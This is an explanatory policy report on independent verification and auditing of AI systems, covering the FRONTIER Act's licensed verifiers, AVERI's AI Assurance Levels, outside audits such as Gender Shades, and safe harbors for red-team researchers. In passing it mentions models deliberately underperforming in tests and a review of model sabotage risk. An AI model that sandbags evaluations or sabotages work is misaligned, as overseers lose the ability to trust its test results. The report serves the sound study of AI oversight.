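An IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings first. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The IVO can't fine anyone, but the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can go to court to collect up to $1 million per violation per day for a breach of these duties.

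The bill doesn't plainly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. Before it was introduced, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that a Trahan aide said the final text would make companies do exactly what the IVO thought necessary. The introduced text only directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could create that duty or something much weaker. Fathom (2026) praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen argues more broadly that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools.

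The rules for verifiers are stricter. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, it loses its independence, or models it verified fail to meet the standard, among other reasons. An IVO can keep its licence after a model fails if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

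But the bill removes another reason for IVOs to be careful, because people harmed in a catastrophe generally couldn't sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Firms might well refuse to enter the market if one mistake could cost them billions, but with this shield a careless IVO has little to lose except its licence. AI Frontiers favours compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would have their own money at stake when they judged a developer's risks. The bill gives developers no comparable shield, dropping Fathom's offer of legal protection in return for verification.

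#### Emergency orders, state laws and timing

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Violating either order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

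No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by another route. That would have mattered in June 2026, when the government used export controls to shut down Fable 5. Officials would have had to identify the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. An administration could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. The procedure also might not be quicker. A provisional order could last longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it until a final order replaced it.

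In return for federal oversight, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the kind the bill targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors' June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development generally, but only for three years. The July bill would block a narrower set of state laws, with no end date.

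The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for assessment but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model for $5 billion, that model would be exempt from IVO assessment until Congress amended the law.

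The system would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the date the first IVO with room for clients is licensed. If the rules took the full 180 days and a licence followed immediately, the first compulsory IVO report could arrive two years after enactment. The annual audits would begin within a year.

US HB9925 has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) also supported it, chiefly because it would create a market for oversight as well as the oversight itself. But Congress has not enacted the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

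### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

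The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would both let the government stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and their thresholds are about the same. Kalkar and colleagues give Anthropic's as 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop the model and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court before blocking a model. Court approval would protect companies from arbitrary or vindictive orders, but a dangerous model might stay in use until the court ruled.

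There is a reasonable case for doing without licences for now. Without accepted criteria for evaluators, a new licensing office could approve the wrong firms or leave developers waiting for a verifier. An administration that disliked a company could also use the licence to pressure its verifier. But without licences, officials could not remove an evaluator whose judgements keep proving wrong, and the threat of removal is central to the regulatory market that Clark, an Anthropic employee, helped devise.

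### Freedman and Scholl on whether the market would work

Freedman and Scholl debated Fathom's model of licensed private verifiers in Transformer in July 2026. Freedman claims, as does Fathom's statement on the FRONTIER Act, that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law. Freedman concludes that legislators should set the goal and let verifiers improve the methods. Scholl hardly disputes this, but he objects to what the verifiers would do once they had clients.

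Freedman thinks independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" about a system from the political choices about what to do with it. Scholl calls this fanciful, because the evidence that vaccines are safe hasn't kept them out of politics. His comparison shows that good evidence can fail to settle a political fight, but not that officials would decide better without it. The FRONTIER Act's standard is a bigger problem for Freedman, because a verifier that weighs a chatbot's benefits against the risk of a massacre is already making part of the political choice.

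Freedman also expects competition to improve the testing. Scholl expects verifiers to compete on speed and price while meeting the lowest standard the government will accept. Their views are closer than they seem, because Hadfield and Clark's own design has private regulators compete on cost and relies on the licence for quality. Competition on price does little harm if the government can set the minimum standard high enough and notice when a verifier falls below it.

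In many markets, buyers help keep standards strict. Scholl observes that someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because they could lose the building. A company buying an AI model may instead see light checks as a sign that the developer has concentrated on useful features, since most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. His argument seems right for catastrophic risk, but it is weaker for everyday failures, where a hospital or bank that buys a faulty system suffers much of the damage itself.

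The most important disagreement is about licences. Freedman relies on the threat of revoking them to keep verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Scholl counters that credit rating agencies had government certification and still gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 crash, because banks could take their business to a more lenient agency. He writes that any penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. He adds that the accountants for FTX, the collapsed crypto exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

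Hadfield and Clark instead blame the same crash on the absence of formal government oversight and on the legal shield that protected the agencies from liability for their errors. The FRONTIER Act would supply the oversight but give IVOs a similar shield. It does improve on the agencies' arrangement in one respect, because the Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment at any time and revoke a licence when a verified model falls short, even if no one has died. This power only helps if the Commerce Department has staff who can recognise a bad assessment.

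Scholl considers assigning verifiers to developers at random, which would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. He rejects the idea because it would also destroy the competition that should drive better testing. He may be too quick to reject it, because government could assign work at random among firms that had shown they could find faults planted in test models, and give more work to those that found the most faults.

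### Catastrophic risk and everyday uses

Kalkar and colleagues accept the case for independent verifiers but object that lawmakers are building the system around frontier companies and catastrophic risk. They think this confuses whom to evaluate with who needs the evidence. Hospitals, schools and employers that use AI want to know how it affects their own services, and verifiers trained to answer developers' questions may not be able to tell them. In a survey Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

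The criticism fits the FRONTIER Act well, since its IVOs would assess only catastrophic risk, but it is less true of the underlying idea. Hadfield and Clark apply regulatory markets to banking, self-driving cars and hiring, and Fathom's rehearsal dealt with insecure code and self-harm. California's new voluntary scheme for designating IVOs also isn't limited to catastrophes. Everyday uses may suit the market better, because there are many more clients to support competing verifiers and officials can often count the results, such as how many qualified older applicants a hiring tool rejects.

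Not every system would need an IVO. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which ones do, based on how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many vulnerable people the system affects and whether existing regulators can already check it. They prefer not to leave this decision to the verifiers, because verifiers could use it to enlarge their own market.

They also report on a 2026 survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones. Respondents found IVOs useful mainly for high-risk systems, where harm could be "severe or hard to reverse", or where existing oversight was insufficient. They ranked technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. They rated a mixture of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The first American IVO laws date from 2026, so these answers are mostly predictions about a system nobody had yet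 seen at work. Still, they suggest that a licensed verifier would be most useful alongside regulators with the power to act on its findings.

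## The case for an auditing profession modelled on accounting

Two licensed verifiers could use different methods and reach different conclusions about the same AI company. Accountants face less of this problem because they belong to a profession with common methods, examinations and rules on conflicts of interest, and can lose the right to practise if they break those rules. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to develop the same way. In Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, private regulators would each choose how to meet the government's goal. A profession would leave auditors some freedom over methods but require common procedures, so that readers could compare reports on different companies.

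Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years, partly as a policy researcher, and left in October 2024. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank, and published the proposal with 47 co-authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Brundage lists Hadfield and Dean Ball among the institute's advisers in *The Launch of AVERI*, so the camps in this debate overlap.

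### What the auditors would check

An accountant checks a company's financial statements and the internal controls behind them. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, to the financial statements, and the developer's safeguards to the internal controls. An AI auditor would verify the developer's claims. A developer could pass that check by claiming almost nothing, so the auditor would also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

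The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or sabotage of AI systems and data, and harm from people's relationships with a system, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every incident that involved a frontier system and did great harm. This is a fair check on familiar risks, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers harms that haven't happened yet.

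The case for auditing whole companies is that a true finding about one system can mislead in several ways. Suppose an auditor correctly reports that a company's public chatbot refuses requests about biological weapons. The company may have given a business partner a preview version with weaker filters. An engineer may relax the public filter a week later. Or the chatbot may refuse to explain a weapon but answer ten innocent-looking questions, and another program may combine the answers into the same help.

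To catch these problems, auditors would examine Osterley's models, management and computing hardware. Computing records matter because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If Osterley can't explain what a tenth of its chips did last month, it has either lost track of its own work or hidden some of it.

Auditors would need far more access than outside evaluators usually get. Depending on the depth of the audit, they would see model versions without safeguards, the models' internal workings, incident reports, meeting notes and training data, and they would interview staff. Companies reasonably fear leaks, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or company laptops, and that no single auditor see everything. Software can also let an outsider test a model without either side revealing its secrets. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one such tool,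 but as of January 2026 only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

### Why private auditors under public rules

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough when models change. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI, since the government already regulates, enforces the law and runs national security policy. Private auditors would therefore conduct the audits, while public authorities set minimum requirements for independence and competence and punish negligent audits.

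The proposed "auditor of auditors" would resemble the PCAOB, the nonprofit body that inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could pay its staff more than a government agency does, but government would approve its standards. Several governments might appoint its board members, so that no single one could control it.

The argument about staff is weaker than it looks. The paper itself estimates that UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, while METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known private evaluators, had at most about 50 and 20 employees. Private auditors would also have to recruit from the same small pool as governments. The argument about power has looked stronger since June 2026, when the government shut down Fable 5 without publishing its criteria. An administration could still pressure private auditors through the body that accredits them, which is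 presumably why the paper wants several governments involved.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants distinguish between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how thorough the check was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for the same purpose. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Their dates are forecasts from January 2026, and for the top two levels they assumed that large investments would be made soon.

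| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Forecast readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the models' internal workings, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
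| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, people and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests and interviews key staff but takes most of the company's statements on trust. An audit at this level can establish that the auditor found no glaring problem in one system at one time. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level.

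At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and reads the records of release decisions. A reader can largely rule out sloppiness and cherry-picked results in the areas the auditor examined. The auditor still assumes that those areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

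AAL-3 auditors can examine anything. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and automated monitoring alerts them to changes that undermine earlier findings. Most attempts at concealment should fail, and a reader can treat the audit's conclusion as very likely true, though a company that tampered with the monitoring might still conceal problems.

AAL-4 comes from arms control, where each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams work without relying on one another, inspect sites unannounced and test the verification equipment for weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues think this could eventually support an agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, a company might cheat using a method nobody had thought of.

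One proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing.

#### Osterley's claim at level 1 and level 4

Take Osterley's claim about biological weapons again, with its limit of two useful answers to 500 hostile requests.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks sending its own private requests through the API, first with the safety filter on and then with it off. Suppose it counts one useful answer with the filter and 40 without. Osterley also provides an organisation chart, a summary of its safeguards and a signed statement about how it trained the model. The auditor can report that the filtered chatbot met the standard during those three weeks. It can't confirm that customers get the same model and filter, or rule out that Osterley secretly trained a second model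 on biology data.

At AAL-4, the claim could cover every model Osterley has, released or not. Osterley's chips would keep tamper-evident records of their work, and auditors would compare those records with the company's list of declared models. The secret biology model would show up as unexplained computing time. Separate teams would test the declared models, visit data centres at short notice and take some chips apart to look for tampering. An employee who knew about a hidden copy could collect a reward for reporting it. The auditors could then vouch for the claim even if Osterley had tried hard to deceive them.

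Neither audit can determine whether two useful answers in 500 is a safe limit. The higher levels do improve the testing in some ways; for example, from AAL-2 upwards, auditors look for models that deliberately underperform in tests. But most of the extra money pays for certainty about what Osterley has and does, so an honest company could pass at AAL-4 with a badly chosen limit.

### Independence rules and AEF-1

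Under the proposed rules, lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they held. A complete ban would shrink the pool of auditors too much, because many experts on frontier models hold shares in the companies that build them. People moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to observe a cooling-off period, although a recent employee might still do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor. Audit firms would also have to keep consulting strictly separate from auditing, and their pay could not depend on what they found.

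Limits on income from one client are harder to set. Other fields often consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. There are few frontier AI developers to audit, and a firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, though they don't propose a number, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work to stay below it.

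An auditor on a fixed fee may still hope for next year's contract, so at AAL-3 someone other than the company would have to pay. The paper lists insurers, regulators and industry levies as possible sources without choosing among them.

Some of these rules already appear in AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce, AVERI and four other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and protects their freedom to choose their methods. It also covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access or publication.

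AEF-1 sets rules for the relationship between evaluator and company, but doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. Brundage, whose colleagues helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed standard that specifies, for instance, when auditors should see information about training and whether they should view it on company laptops.

### Who would ask for audits, and who funds AVERI

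If the law doesn't require audits, the pressure for them has to come from elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Brundage expects it to come from large customers, insurers and investors. A bank that runs key processes on Osterley's model might want an audit before it signs. The insurer that covers the bank's losses from failures in those processes might want one too. Investors might also insist, because a listed AI company that skipped audits could face shareholder lawsuits if an accident sank its share price.

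This pressure would be uneven. Safe Superintelligence has not prioritised selling products, so it has few customers who could demand an audit. Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues also accept that insurance suits the operational risks of using AI better than the "fundamentally uncertain" risks of developing frontier models. Market demand would therefore probably be strongest for audits of ordinary reliability and weakest for audits of claims like Osterley's about biological weapons. The paper proposes that governments require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence, and it treats a legal mandate as a hedge in case markets don't do enough.

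AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, towards a goal of $13 million for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom, the AI Underwriting Company, which is a specialised AI insurer, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of the funding, and that five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have offered free use of their models.

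The insurer has a commercial interest in the outcome. Brundage told Kahn that the insurer supports auditing partly as a way to check compliance with the standards it is writing. Two of the paper's authors work there. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company Raises $15 Million Seed Funding* (Chowdhry, 2025) lists Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the insurer's investors. None of this shows that money shaped the proposal, and AVERI does not plan to become a commercial auditor. But Brundage expects insurers to help create demand for audits, and one of them is also funding the campaign for audits.

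### The profession as it exists

Britain has gone further than most countries in planning such a profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) values the country's AI assurance market, which includes software tools and advice as well as auditing, at £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimates that it employs 12,500 people. The roadmap's foreword counts more than 524 companies in the market, while its introduction estimates 161 UK-based assurance firms. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that only about 80 companies specialise in assurance. Independent third-party firms make up a small part of the market, so its total value is a poor guide to how many auditors could examine a frontier developer.

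To raise quality, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms use (such as a method for testing bias), or accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to start with individuals. Process certification can be slow and expensive, and it could imply a consensus on methods that doesn't exist. Accreditation would be difficult because firms offer such different services.

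The first steps are modest. A consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills the work requires, and map the information assurance firms need from clients. The UK government thinks a regulated professional body may be premature, though auditing could be the first specialism to get its own certificate. It has also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

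Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, and their answers raise doubts about starting by certifying individuals. Nearly all favoured some form of certification or accreditation, but they couldn't agree on what assurance work involves. Many thought their own organisation was best placed to certify people. One said that some existing certificates "just look nice". Another estimated that the practices for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, overlap by only about 20% with those for other generative models. The government's objection that process certificates freeze methods too early therefore applies to personal certificates too. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, which would help, though someone would have to keep every track current.

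The sample is small, and several interviewees sell audits or training. Their complaints about standards are more persuasive, because good standards would make their services easier to sell. The interviewees complained mainly about ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Hadfield and Clark also criticise. They said that an auditor often checks only whether a process exists. One auditor said that a company could comply with some requirements by doing very little or an enormous amount.

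ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It should make those bodies more competent and consistent, but it can't make 42001 more demanding, so even an excellent auditor may certify a weak process.

### How far the comparison with accounting holds

Accountants have settled rules on when a sale counts as income and how to value a factory. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted auditing criteria that detailed. Accountants can also ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but nobody outside Osterley keeps a record of what its models can do.

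Accountants have also had a long time to learn from their mistakes. When a company that passed its audit collapses, as Enron did, investigators can work out what the auditor missed. AI auditors have only a few pilot projects to learn from. If an AAL-1 audit wrongly cleared Osterley's chatbot, nobody might find out until an attacker succeeded.

Brundage and colleagues say they would adopt only part of the accounting model. They say financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, so they want AI auditors either to state that deception is outside their scope or to carry out the much deeper checks required at higher audit levels. They also borrow from penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a computer system to find its weaknesses, and from aviation, where investigators learn from near-misses.

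Supporters of this model think auditing can start before detailed standards exist, because auditors can check companies against the law and the companies' own commitments. An oversight body would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. It could also have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the results, so that the profession would have a record of its errors without waiting for a disaster. Supporters want to start now because many industries accepted rigorous checks only after people died. The United States, for example, made approval of new drugs compulsory after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

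The reply is convincing for questions of fact. Accountants every day answer questions like whether Osterley followed its release procedure or tested the same model that it sells, and a second team could catch a first team's mistake. The reply is less convincing for the judgement that a model is safe, because two teams that test it with the same poor set of requests can reach the same wrong conclusion.

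The levels may also confuse the public. Many people believe a financial audit guarantees that there was no fraud, although auditors promise much less. After a three-week AAL-1 audit, Osterley could truthfully advertise that independent auditors had examined its chatbot, and few customers would know that AAL-1 is the lowest level.

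## The case for academics, nonprofits and outside researchers

If two audit teams test a system with the same poor set of requests, someone outside both teams has to notice. Academics, journalists and nonprofits are well placed to do so, because the company did not choose them and can't tell them what to test. They usually publish what they find. Some also represent people who did not buy the system but are affected by it. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji, who co-wrote *Outsider Oversight*, illustrated this with police software. A developer's internal audit tends to serve the police department that buys the software, not the people the police use it on.

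It also matters that outside researchers can choose what to investigate. Bogen argues that open-ended exploration can reveal unforeseen harms, while testing against a specific measure is better at getting a company to act. The best-known outside audit of an AI product did both.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research examined software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another. NIST had already tested such software and found it less accurate on women. NIST had also looked for ethnic differences by country of origin, but none of the ten locations it used was in Africa or the Caribbean.

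For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a better test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a standard six-point scale. The researchers then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, using the same commercial interfaces available to any developer.

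The products were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the photographs, accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. The European parliaments' pictures tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African photographs, which were good and consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else.

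They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Gap between best and worst groups, 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
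|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, and all three had improved most on darker-skinned women. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public naming caused the improvement, but nobody had measured those two in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers had not given them the photographs, which makes it less likely that the companies tuned their products to this one test, although the 2018 paper described the set well enough for someone to rebuild it.

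In the follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini also measured an error rate of 17% for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. IBM had reported 3.5% from its own version of the test, counting only the cases in which the software was at least 99% confident. Both figures could be accurate, but a customer who saw only IBM's would have underestimated how often the software made mistakes.

The improvement was also limited to the task that outsiders had tested, and did not extend to face matching, the related task that police forces use. When NIST later studied 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person, it found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Microsoft stopped offering gender classification to new customers in June 2022, citing risks such as stereotyping and unfair denial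 of services.

### Outside audits in 2025 and 2026

Hiring software also suits this approach. In May 2026 Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and colleagues published what Stanford HAI calls the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. They reported that the tools can produce racial bias and "systemic rejection". A single employer would struggle to find patterns across many employers because it sees only its own applicants.

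Outsiders have also checked the data that social media companies give researchers. *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) summarises studies that found the official research tools leave out about half of what users see on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Researchers who rely on those tools could therefore be studying a different feed from the one users saw.

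Outsiders can't audit a system if nobody will give them the records, and even officials can have this problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor asked the state unemployment agency for data on its automated system. The agency, which depended on the outside company that had built the system, failed to provide credible, complete data on time. If a state auditor can't get the records, a university researcher has little chance without new legal rights.

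### Raji's three-part proposal

Raji wants the United States to create those rights, along with institutions to support outside auditors. She proposed a national system for reporting incidents, a board to oversee auditors, and a regulator to make sure that companies give certified auditors access to their data.

The reporting system would help regulators decide what to audit. Someone wrongly refused credit or a flat could file a complaint, and regulators would look for AI systems that attract many complaints. *Outsider Oversight* cites evidence that this can work, since complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as bad street conditions, so a system that only waits for complaints would miss some of the people most at risk. People also can't complain about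 software they don't know exists, so Raji and her co-authors want public disclosure of the algorithms in use.

The board would certify auditors, set their standards and discipline those who break the rules. It resembles the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues later proposed, but Raji's group would explicitly extend certification to public interest groups, law firms and journalists. They worry that academics left to themselves would favour questions new enough to publish over questions that matter to the people affected. They also prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licences, because licensing tends to reduce the number of practitioners and there is only mixed evidence that it raises quality.

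Outside auditors' access to AI systems would be controlled. NIST already tests facial recognition products through a custom interface, which lets it measure their accuracy while protecting the companies' models. A certified auditor could work similarly, and would lose its credentials if it sold a company's secrets to a competitor. Audit reports, or at least summaries of them, would go into a registry so that companies could not hide them. Raji suggested in 2021 that the Federal Trade Commission, which can already demand information from companies, share its access with auditors it had vetted.

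The proposal also includes legal protection, which outside researchers have needed. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertisements. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it.

### A safe harbor for good-faith testers

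Companies could remove part of this threat without waiting for Congress. Suppose a university biologist uses an ordinary account to send Osterley's chatbot 500 hostile requests about biological weapons. To Osterley, the biologist looks like an attacker. Osterley may close the account after 30 requests, which would also stop the biologist from using it for any other research. In principle, Osterley could also sue.

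Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited most tests of this kind. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing work. The paper's account of how this discourages research comes from informal conversations among people who do such research, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out anyone who was deterred entirely.

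They ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Researchers must report problems promptly, usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The company cannot be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or it could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

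Attackers could claim to be researchers. This is less of a problem for lawsuits, because a court would look at what the person actually did and would not protect someone who had used the chatbot's answers to hurt people. It is more of a problem for accounts, since a review after the fact comes too late if the chatbot has already revealed something dangerous. For requests like the biologist's, approval in advance seems safer. It would also let Osterley trace any misuse to the university that had vouched for the account.

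OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. A company cannot exempt researchers from criminal law, which in some places prohibits generating certain images even for a test.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, calls for a standard form for testers to report flaws, company programmes that accept reports on a wide range of problems, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. Sharing reports this way matters because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

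### The European right to data

Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter (now X) ended free access for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, the following year. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act makes access a legal duty for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

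Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get platform data. Under Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, they can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, in a form that software can collect in bulk. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. Under Article 40(4), which has applied fully since October 2025, researchers who meet stricter conditions can ask a national regulator to obtain data that isn't public.

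In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. X had accepted only 4.7% of their requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the access X did give matched a subscription anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. X had also turned down applicants who could not prove that they would use the data only to study systemic risks. *Digital Services Act* (Netzpolitik, 2026) explains that the Commission rejected this test, treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay, and said qualifying researchers may collect public data automatically without the platform's permission.

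Researchers can also go to court to enforce their right to platform data. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free use of its public data until June 30, for research on risks around Hungary's elections. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, note that the group had lost an earlier case about German elections because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. To use this right, a researcher may need a lawyer and may have to act quickly.

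The route to private data has been tested much less. The regulator checks the application and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can propose changes or other data, and a disagreement may go to mediation. Most of the large platforms are in Ireland. The law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request this data and had reportedly rejected one application. On May 19 the European Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

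This law now covers at least one major AI product, ChatGPT. The EU has designated it as a very large search engine because the law has no category for AI systems, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. A researcher could therefore ask for data on how Europeans use ChatGPT, but this is not a right to test an unreleased model. Stravato Emes also points out that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. To learn that, researchers would also have to work with the users.

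### Checking the tests and the auditors

Academics could also check whether the tests used in audits measure what they are supposed to measure. Kalkar and colleagues want separate "validation institutions", which could be academic labs, to study audit methods and publish materials that let others repeat the work. Forensic science has similar reviews, in which scientists examine how much evidence supports a technique and when it fails.

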